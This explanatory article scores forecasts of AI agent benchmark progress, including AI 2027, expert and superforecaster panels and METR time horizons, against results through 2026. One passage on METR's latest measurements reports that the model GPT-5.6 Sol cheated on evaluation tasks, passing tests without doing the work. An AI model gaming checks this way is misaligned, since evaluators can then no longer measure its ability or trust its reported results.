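The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 10.5 points too high, though the share of the predicted gain that agents achieved depends on the starting score. AI Futures Project starts from 72%, which means agents made only a fifth of the gain. But that score is close to the o3 result that the survey organisers had rejected. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread from August 2025, puts the best score when the scenario came out at about 64%. From there, agents made half of the predicted gain.

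Some readers thought scores from several attempts should count, because the footnote referred to "coding agents", which can try more than once. OpenAI's codex-1 had reached 83.86% by May 2025 if a task counted as solved when any of eight attempts passed. That is close to the forecast of 85%, but codex-1 could not select the correct attempt from the eight. Claude Sonnet 4's score of 80.2% is a fairer comparison because it made several attempts and submitted only one, and by that measure the forecast was 5 points too high. Single-attempt scores passed 85% between late February and April 2026, at least six months later than forecast.

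The accuracy of the OSWorld forecast of 65% by mid-2025 depends on which date counts as mid-2025. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, a forum post from July 2025, treated 65% as a 20-point jump from the record at the time. Its author guessed that OpenAI's new ChatGPT Agent would fall short, partly because OpenAI would have advertised such a jump. The record then rose to 60%, on 4 August according to a comment in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*. The forecast was therefore about 20 points too high in mid-July and about 4 points too high in early August. AI Futures Project graded the coding forecast with a model from August. By that standard, the OSWorld forecast was close, as 84% of the predicted gain from Operator's 38% had happened. A system built on GPT-5 reached 69.9% on 3 October.

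The scenario's footnotes give different OSWorld scores for a typical skilled non-expert, 70% in the one for mid-2025 and 80% in the one for early 2026. The students who tried the tasks had scored about 72%, so agents reached the students' level some months before they reached 80%.

Agents beat the Cybench forecast in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 87.5%, even if the tasks Anthropic left out are counted as failures. Kokotajlo and colleagues had described 85% as the level of a top professional team on hacking tasks that take such teams four hours. They forecast higher scores on both Cybench and OSWorld than the median respondent to the 2025 survey, and their forecasts were closer to the results. However, they wrote a few months later and forecast for slightly later dates.

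### What the 65% figure measures

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's forecasts for 2025 using a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means progress matched the scenario, and 2 means it was twice as fast. For example, a quantity that takes ten months to reach the level the scenario gave for the sixth month has a pace of 0.6. Where the scenario implies steady growth, the pace equals the share of the predicted gain that happened, so SWE-bench Verified would have a pace of roughly 0.2.

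AI Futures Project put the overall result at about 65%. It grouped the forecasts into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the type of average. Counting each forecast equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 forecasts are about computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. AI Futures Project preferred the lower figure because it considers computing power less informative than the other categories about how fast AI is progressing.

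At most five of these forecasts concern agents, because the rest cover computing power, revenue, company valuations and "uplift", the extent to which AI speeds up research on AI software. The published discussion of agents' scores covers only SWE-bench Verified and time horizon. The uplift forecast did badly mainly because the authors now think uplift in early 2025, at the start of the scenario, was lower than they had assumed. Multiplying the predicted gain in a benchmark forecast by 0.65 would be a mistake, because that correction would have been far too small for SWE-bench Verified and too large for OSWorld.

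AI Futures Project used the multiplier, 0.65, to adjust the scenario's dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the multiplier gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

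AI Futures Project should also have expected a pace somewhat below 1. In a note added in November 2025, it explained that 2027 had been the team's most likely single year for human-level AI, but that their medians were somewhat later. When an event could come much later than its most likely year but only a little earlier, a scenario built around that year should run ahead of reality more often than not. The 65% is therefore a fair measure of the scenario's accuracy, but it slightly understates the accuracy of the team's actual forecasts.

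### The two time-horizon curves

The scenario's forecast of time horizon has two grades, 1.04 and 0.66, because the graph that the authors published did not match their own model. Both grades refer to the 80% time horizon. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon $h_p$ for any success rate $p$ from the 50% horizon $h$ and the slope $\beta$:

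$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For an 80% success rate, the bracket equals 1/4. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.81. If $\beta$ is lower, the success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer, so the two horizons are further apart. A new model can therefore have a much longer 50% horizon than the last one but nearly the same 80% horizon.

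The published graph showed the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. In August, tdko pointed out how far away that was. GPT-5 had raised the record to only 25 minutes, from the 20 minutes reached by o3 and Claude Opus 4. Reaching four hours on time would have required almost tenfold growth in under five months, or a doubling about every six and a half weeks. tdko took this as strong evidence against the model behind the graph.

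That model is "superexponential", meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time, the next two take 4.5 and about 4 months, and the total for any number of doublings never exceeds 50 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at a definite date. The curve looks much like an ordinary exponential at first, so the two are hard to tell apart from early data, but a small change in the settings moves the date when the horizon becomes infinite by years.

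AI Futures Project later found an error in the graph. To grade the underlying model, the organization went back to the April 2025 version and picked a central trajectory among those that reach a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do the work of the best human programmer faster and more cheaply. The measured 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of that trajectory and 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. The comparison adjusts for METR's revised set of tasks.

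The grade for the erroneous curve is the right one for judging the public forecast, because readers saw that curve in 2025, and it was too fast. The 1.04 is better evidence about the authors' model, but they calculated it after the results were known and had some freedom in choosing the trajectory. They also report that their newer model would have produced a grade between the two grades if they had used it in April 2025.

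### Named forecasters in the 2025 survey

Several people who worked on AI 2027 also answered the 2025 survey. AI Futures Project published the ranks of only the staff who agreed to be named, so the published ranks may leave out colleagues who did badly. Ajeya Cotra published her own assessment.

| Forecaster | Rank among 413 | Answered | Errors on agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | 3rd | Before o3 | Too high on nearly all |
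| Jonas Vollmer | 10th | After o3 | Worst on SWE-bench Verified, too high |
| Thomas Larsen | 16th | After o3 | Worst on RE-Bench, too high |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 41st | Before o3 | Worst on RE-Bench, too high |
| Eli Lifland | Anonymous | — | Too low on Cybench, too high on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench |

"Worst" here means relative to other respondents. Kokotajlo's rank understates how well he did, because people who answered after o3 had more information. He came 8th of the 138 who answered before o3 (top 6%), while Larsen came 14th of the 275 who answered afterwards (top 5%).

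Cotra placed third even though, as she reported in Planned Obsolescence, she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. Her rank depended on how the other respondents did. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, so a forecast of 95% would have been too high but still much closer. On OSWorld, any forecast between 72.6% and 85% would have been too high but closer than the median. The median forecast was too high only on SWE-bench Verified. Her rank may also reflect the survey's other questions, including those on OpenAI's risk ratings, where she did fine, and revenue, where she did very badly.

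Cotra's verdict on OSWorld may also be out of date. She published it on 14 January 2026, and the accepted result rose from 66.3% to 72.6% around that time. A forecast of 70%, for example, would be too high by the first figure but too low by the second.

Lifland, who stayed anonymous on the leaderboard, described his forecasts in a forum comment a few weeks before the end of 2025. They were too low on Cybench, about right on OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. His worst miss was on RE-Bench. The later correction to OSWorld probably means his forecast there was slightly too low.

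Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland all forecast RE-Bench scores that were too high, and AI 2027's forecast of 1.3 also looks too high. The median respondent was almost exactly right. RE-Bench is the benchmark closest to AI research itself, so it matters most for the AI 2027 scenario, which depends on AI getting good at AI research early. On Cybench, Vollmer, Larsen and Kokotajlo did particularly well relative to other respondents, because agents improved faster than the crowd expected. The same general optimism could explain both results. High ranks are some evidence of skill, but the crowd's forecasts were too low on two of the four agent benchmarks that year, so a year with slower progress would have been a better test.

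### From 24 hours to more than 100

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. The record at the time was Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes. The horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate it would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Her forecast was higher because growth might have sped up recently. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours, and her 80th was a horizon too long for METR to measure well but "in reality" around 40 hours.

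By early March, Cotra thought her forecast of 24 hours was much too low. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate of its horizon, about 12 hours, implied that the horizon had more than doubled in that time. Cotra was cautious about this estimate because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model succeeded on most of the tasks, leaving few long ones to separate a good model from a very good one. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she gave more weight to a simpler count. Of METR's 19 software tasks that should take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. With ten months to go, she no longer found it plausible that agents would end the year failing half of all 24-hour tasks. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

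Cotra also had a reason to expect the time-horizon measure itself to break down. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before, but one person can divide up a month-long project by writing a design document and handing out the parts. If most very long projects can be divided into shorter tasks, then an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to do projects of almost any length by managing copies of itself. The time horizon would then rise sharply without the agents becoming much better at any one task. A colleague at METR, where Cotra now works, suggested measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person. Cotra doubted that long projects could be divided completely, since breaking up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

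*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) contains METR's latest measurements. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR had added much longer tasks to measure this.

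If a working week is 40 hours and the figure is a 50% horizon, Cotra's January forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7, or nearly three months of progress at the current rate. The result would then be at about her 80th percentile. Her March guess looks too high so far. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it takes almost five months to go from 40 to 100 hours. Counting from GPT-6 Astra in September, a model would reach 100 hours in early 2027. METR could still report a higher figure for a newer model before the end of the year.

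Neither error is large compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Opus 4.5, so even Cotra's starting point could have been off by a factor of about two. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. If METR's human times were all too high or all too low by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts as well as successful ones would raise the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't alter the rate of growth. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could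 change the doubling time.

It therefore makes more sense to compare these forecasts by how fast they expected the horizon to grow.

| Source | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, trend from 2019 | 6.8 months |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, until early 2026 | 5.5 months |
| Cotra, January 2026 (implied) | 5 to 6 months |
| Lifland, April 2026 | 4.5 months |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 4 months |
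| METR's November 2026 figures, as Faisal reports them | 3.6 months |

All of these forecasters expected slower growth than METR found, and the later forecasts were closer. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave three reasons for changing their forecast in April: METR's revised tasks showed a faster trend, new models had kept up with it, and they had looked more closely at the existing data. Extrapolating only the most recent growth would have been more accurate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that growth at tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months. For a model released in September 2026, extrapolating at that rate from Opus 4.5's horizon gives about 30 hours, and from Opus 4.6's just under 50. The reported horizon of a working week falls between the two. Commenters on the post made a good argument for caution at the time.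 The 50% horizon had grown much faster than the 80% horizon, although the two had always moved together, so some of the growth might have been noise.

AI 2027's trajectory for the 80% horizon, which was on pace for 2025 at 1.04, reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026. If the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is still what it was for GPT-5, a 50% horizon of 40 hours means an 80% horizon of only about seven hours. The trajectory would then be four doublings ahead of the results, or more than a year at the current rate. The ratio for the newest models could be quite different, but no possible ratio would close the gap, because the 80% horizon can't be longer than the 50% horizon. The trajectory has probably been much too fast for 2026.

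Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, now rely less on time horizon and prefer to extrapolate uplift. They object that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to fully automated coding, and that people disagree strongly about whether the trend is superexponential. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of this kind. It starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. It concludes that AI is already speeding up research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. This estimate is much less certain than a benchmark score, since METR would not be surprised by a true speed anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

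### Forecasts of tasks instead of scores

Cotra's January forecasts also included ten tasks that don't belong to any benchmark. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of the five easier tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. Some of the tasks, such as playing a video game or organising a party, test agents over long periods. If her probabilities were right, AI would manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones.

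She checked them on 13 August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026). Of the easier five, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem of the year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably made a simple visual novel. Claude Opus 4.7 completed Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and in June Claude Fable completed a later game in the series in about 50 hours. The evidence on organising a child's birthday party was unclear, and a coherent four-minute film looked likely by the end of the year. Of the harder five, no agent had organised a wedding, and she counted only a publishable mathematics paper as achieved "in spirit", because AI had proved the results but might not explain them well enough.

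Cotra concluded that AI was mastering the tasks 30–50% faster than she had predicted. This was her own judgement, made with help from two AI models whose assessments of the birthday party task differed, so it is less certain than a benchmark result. She also noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are easier for AI. She judged AI to be well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, a bit ahead in playing and designing games, and roughly on schedule in logistics and video.

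Company leaders, whose forecasts get the most attention, seem never to have published a forecast of an agent's benchmark score. They forecast when AI will reach human level or automate some kind of work, and those claims are hard to score without deciding what would count. Todd found the leaders only slightly too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026. As a rule of thumb, he says, what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. In March 2025, Todd made his own forecasts by extending existing trends to the end of 2026, and his numbers were too low.

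## Forecasts by expert panels and superforecasters

Recruited panels were predicting AI test scores before most agent benchmarks existed, and became known for underestimating the scores. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a forecasting contest with cash prizes. Its forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to be about 13% in June 2022, but it was 50%. MATH isn't an agent benchmark, because the model only answers each question, and neither are the other tests in these early contests.

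Forecasts on a larger set of questions from the same years were less one-sided. In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. An analyst whose work Open Philanthropy published calculated the share of the crowd's probability that lay below the true value on each question. If a crowd is unbiased, that share is equally likely to be 5%, 50% or 95%, and the 69 questions as a whole fit this pattern. But results on benchmarks tended to be higher than the crowd expected, while results on computing power and the number of research papers tended to be lower.

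The analyst doubted that the second group of questions was very informative about AI. One, for example, was about the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run simulations. The crowd was also not very accurate in general. Despite the prize money, about 30% of its forecasts scored worse than a forecast that spread probability evenly over the range, and forecasts were no more accurate on questions with 100 forecasters than on those with 25.

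### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

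| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A 10% forecast isn't necessarily a mistake if the event happens, since one in ten such events should happen. Four such events out of four look worse, but all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. The experts were also surprised, but they had given each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had.

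Superforecasters did worse than experts on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts' median forecasts for the price of green hydrogen and for carbon capture were further from the results than the superforecasters' were.

Individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median still did not beat the trend formula, though there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula.

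Accuracy on these short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with how likely people thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Similarly, the 2025 survey found that people with short and long timelines forecast benchmark scores about equally well.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The same institute launched a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The organisers looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, so the experts did not have to be good forecasters. The panel is therefore quite different from the 2025 survey's respondents, who were mostly junior and had chosen to take part.

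Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public site for geopolitical forecasts.

When a question asks for a number, panellists usually give a median and their 25th and 75th percentiles. They also explain their reasoning. In the first three rounds, or "waves", the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the explanations averaged 92 words. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which is visible from a median alone.

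Those first waves covered general AI progress, scientific discovery, and AI adoption. FrontierMath was the benchmark in their main results. A question about coding followed in Wave 4, at the end of 2025, and one about agents in Wave 8, in spring 2026.

### A five-year forecast that came true within weeks

In Wave 4 of the survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, respondents forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

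The forecast for 2026 was therefore at least 19 points too low, and models reached the score expected for 2030 about five years early. In log-odds, the error for 2026 is at least 1.1, slightly more than the 2025 survey's error on Cybench. The error could still grow but can't shrink, because the problems on the site change over time and the institute will count the result as 33% or higher even if models do worse on a later set.

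In LiveCodeBench Pro, a model has to write programs that pass tests for self-contained problems like those in programming competitions. It isn't a full agent benchmark, because the model doesn't have to find a bug in a large codebase or operate a browser. Progress on such problems may have little to do with progress on SWE-bench, where the survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was too high.

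A reader of the institute's post raised a more serious objection, that the set had only 15 hard problems. When the panel answered, the top four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, just two more than those four models had together. In numbers of problems, the median expert had expected the best model to solve one more by the end of 2026 and four more by 2030.

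Luck matters with so few problems. A model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. If four equally good models tried, the chance that at least one would do so could be as high as 18%. GPT-5.2's score is therefore decent evidence that models were better than the experts expected, but poor evidence of how much better. The possibility of luck doesn't excuse the forecast, because the question was about the best score on this test, and every forecaster could have allowed for a lucky result on a small set.

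The experts' median also hides a lot of disagreement within the panel. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

### Time horizon at the end of 2026

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task that it completes 80% of the time. The longest at the start of the wave was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the forecasts and the year in which each group expected a horizon of eight hours. The doubling times below are derived from those answers.

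| Group | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Doubling time until then | Year of an 8-hour horizon | Doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 29–39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 10–20 months |
| Public | 3.0 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 85–93 months |

The experts and superforecasters expected growth to continue at almost exactly its long-run rate. Starting from 1.5 hours and doubling every 207 days, the rate Kwa and colleagues had found, gives 3.5 hours at the end of December. But the more recent trend was faster. In the same month, Lifland and Kokotajlo were assuming doubling times of 4.5 and 4 months, which would have given about 5.5 and 6.5 hours.

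On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was above the public's forecast for the end of the year. Agents had made 84% of the gain that the median expert predicted, with more than seven months of the year left. The model's very high score on SWE-bench Verified had been public since April, so panellists who knew about it had reason to think that the figure of 1.5 hours was out of date.

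The experts' answers about eight-hour tasks are harder to reconcile with their forecast of 3.4 hours for December 2026. If the horizon reached eight hours only in 2030, its doubling time would have to lengthen from seven months to between two and a half and three years. It seems more likely that the experts answered the two questions separately, without working out the growth rate they implied, than that many of them expected such a slowdown. Some may also have read "8 hours or more" in the second question as including much longer tasks. The superforecasters' two answers are more consistent with each other, though they also imply a slowdown.

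### The latest measurement

The December forecast is hard to score precisely because METR's old tasks became too easy. Only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert. In August 2026, Mythos Preview was still the last model on METR's list, and several newer models had no published time horizon.

METR's reviewers check suspicious runs by hand and change the score if an agent passed a test without doing the task. In June they concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated too often for them to give a reliable time horizon. Metavert reports that the model's horizon was about 11 hours if they counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours if they left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if they counted cheating as success. METR did not endorse any of these numbers.

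Faisal reported that the November update by Kinniment and colleagues found a 50% horizon of one working week. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons hasn't changed since GPT-5, the 80% horizon would be about seven hours. That would be twice the experts' forecast for December and nearly the eight hours they expected in 2030.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September, almost eight times the experts' forecast. That figure is an estimate converted from scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, not a measurement, and it would put the 80% horizon surprisingly close to the reported 50% horizon. The last measured 80% horizon, 3 hours 6 minutes, is slightly below the forecasts of 3.4 and 3.5 hours. Given how much models have improved since May, those forecasts are almost certainly too low, but nobody can yet say whether they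 are off by a factor of two or eight.

Naam cites the 26.7-hour figure to criticise it. Data from inside OpenAI and Google imply 80% horizons of only about 12 and 9 minutes on the companies' own research work. If the panel had been asked about that kind of work, 3.4 hours would have been far too high. One reply to Naam is that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If 15% were, a model would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

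METR's new tasks show a similar gap. Some require judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But they rated the work of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been clearly below it. The panel's forecast will be judged on software tasks with automatic checks, where agents do best.

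### Experts and superforecasters compared

In 2022 the superforecasters were clearly more sceptical about AI than the experts, but by 2025 most of the difference had gone. Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups agreed on most questions, and that the experts tended to expect slightly more progress where they didn't. Forecasts did not differ systematically between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists.

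The superforecasters expected time horizons to grow slightly faster than the experts did. The two groups' forecasts for the end of 2026 differed by only six minutes, which is too little to matter. They differed more on when agents would handle eight-hour tasks, with the superforecasters expecting 2028 and the experts 2030. The earlier date now looks like the better forecast, although it is probably still too late.

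The superforecasters seem to have changed their minds more than the experts did. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters may have a habit of revising forecasts when new evidence comes in, or they may have moved more just because they started lower and had more to correct. Todd's finding that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did might not hold for their newer forecasts.

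Neither group seems to have forecast a full agent benchmark between 2023 and 2025. The 2022 tournament took place before the benchmarks covered here existed, and the panel's only coding question from 2025 was about programming problems. Their first forecast of a full agent benchmark is for December 2026. It has no final result yet, so the coverage of their intervals can't be calculated.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, consider the shortage of resolved forecasts a general weakness of AI forecasting. They also note that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release. A question asked in 2025 about a score in 2030 may therefore never get a useful answer. Questions about the next six to twelve months would build a track record much sooner.

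## Why forecasts came out too low or too high

Few forecasters explained their forecasts. The main exception is the 2025 survey, in which some respondents gave their reasons, including a few dozen for Cybench. These respondents may have thought differently from the rest, so their explanations can only suggest why the group's forecasts were too low or too high.

### Hard tasks and withheld scores on Cybench

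Epoch AI attributes the low Cybench forecasts partly to respondents who argued that the tasks were hard and partly to the belief that companies would withhold high hacking scores. It is unclear how the respondents who cited difficulty arrived at a specific forecast.

Task difficulty alone is a poor basis for a forecast because the starting score already reflects it. Agents failed most Cybench tasks in late 2024 because the tasks were hard, but a forecaster also needs to know how fast scores are rising. Extending the trend would have helped only a little. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did so, and their forecast was still 16 points too low. Forecasters can check a forecast based on difficulty by converting it into a number of tasks. A score of 62% means that agents solve about 25 of the 40 tasks, so the forecaster should have some idea which 15 they will still fail. Agents ended up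 failing only about seven.

The respondents who expected companies to withhold scores were partly right about OpenAI. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues noted that o3 still had no public Cybench score. But OpenAI had disclosed its models' hacking ability on a different test, its own set of professional hacking tasks, where o1 scored 23%, o3 scored 58% and Deep Research, an agent for online research, scored 70%.

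Only one company has to publish a high score for the best published score to be high. If three companies each had a 50% chance of withholding their scores and decided independently, all three would do so only one time in eight. Anthropic published the 82% that settled the question. The survey's respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of its models' hacking risk, so as a group they can't have been very confident that companies would conceal such skills. Readers who suspect that a new forecast assumes companies will withhold scores can ask for separate forecasts of the best score achieved and the best score published. A large gap between the two would mean that the forecast depends on a guess about company policy.

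### OSWorld without the graphical interface

Respondents who gave low OSWorld forecasts tended to think the tasks required understanding images, which language models struggled with. Those who gave high forecasts saw the remaining obstacles as engineering problems that researchers would solve with more time and effort.

The low forecasters overestimated how much the tasks depend on vision. Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld and found that about 15% of the tasks need only a command line, and that agents can do a further 30% by using the command line and Python instead of the mouse. This works because the scripts check only the computer's final state, not how the agent reached it. Few forecasters probably knew this at the time, although the survey's briefing gave a hint of it by mentioning that GPT-4 had set the first OSWorld record, 12.24%, using only a text description of the screen.

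The shortcut can't account for the whole miss, though. An agent that solved all of those command-line tasks and nothing else would score 45%, well below the median forecast of 60%. To reach 72.6%, it would also have to solve half of the tasks that do need the graphical interface. Agents that work purely from images have also improved a great deal. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.7 at 78.0% and GPT-5.5 at 78.7%, and also reports that coding agents can solve many of the supposedly graphical tasks from the command line. Respondents who doubted agents' vision were therefore probably wrong about what the tasks required and about how quickly vision would improve. If a forecaster argues that a benchmark requires a skill AI lacks, it is worth reading a few of the tasks to see whether agents could solve them without it.

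### Trends fitted to older models

The fitted trend's forecast for the best SWE-bench agents was too high. Using data from before the reasoning models should, by itself, have made every forecast too low, so something else must have lowered those agents' scores.

Pimpale and colleagues could not have foreseen a change in the trend from their backtest. They had so few models that some test periods lasted only two months, and they acknowledged that they had little evidence about longer periods. Their actual forecasts covered eleven months.

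Survey respondents knew about reasoning models, but this didn't consistently improve their forecasts. Respondents who cited these models as a reason for high forecasts tended to overshoot on both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. A new kind of model is a good reason to expect faster progress, but forecasters can't tell from that alone how much faster scores will rise on a particular benchmark.

Readers can judge a fitted trend by checking which models it includes and whether the newest ones lie above the line. If they do, the trend may already have changed.

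### Did faulty tasks hold back SWE-bench Verified?

Respondents mainly justified high SWE-bench forecasts by arguing that coding suited reasoning models, that companies optimised their models specifically for this benchmark, and that scores already above 70% would soon climb to the limit of around 90%. Anthropic often put its SWE-bench result first when it announced a model. Epoch AI broadly agrees with these arguments and finds it "slightly puzzling" that scores did not end 2025 closer to 90%.

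For a while, scores seemed to level off below 90%. They should have stayed there if faulty tasks had made 90% unattainable. OpenAI noted in February 2026 that the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 80.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.6%, as one would expect if the best models had all solved every task that could be solved.

Estimates of the number of faulty tasks vary widely. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found 85 tasks (17%) that none of the five best systems of the time had solved. They inspected 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) to be invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%. They were deliberately strict, rejecting one task because the issue mentioned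 only negative hours but the tests also checked negative minutes. With looser standards the figure would be closer to 5%, so they settled on a range of 5–10%.

OpenAI's 2026 audit found 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. In 49 of them, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working fix with a different name would fail. In 26 tasks, the tests covered more than the issue described. In one of these, the human programmer's fix to a sympy function corrected three bugs, but the agent was told about only one. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

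An agent may still be able to pass a faulty task. It might guess the name `get_annotation` from similar functions in the code, or find the other two sympy bugs by testing its work thoroughly. Brand and Denain's 10% includes tasks that one or two systems had passed. Subtracting the share of faulty tasks from 100% therefore sets the ceiling too low, as later scores showed.

| Evidence | Highest attainable score |
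|---|---|
| OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks | 83.6%, if all of them are impossible |
| Brand and Denain's 5–10% | 90–95%, if all of them are impossible |
| Tasks solved at least once in Epoch AI's runs | At least 87% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | At least 93.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | At least 96.0% |

The 87% was already evidence against a ceiling near 81%, because any task that a model has solved must be solvable. It was also probably an underestimate, since scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. Anthropic then reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview and later 96.0% for Claude Opus 5. To score that high, Opus 5 must have passed most of the tasks that OpenAI considered faulty.

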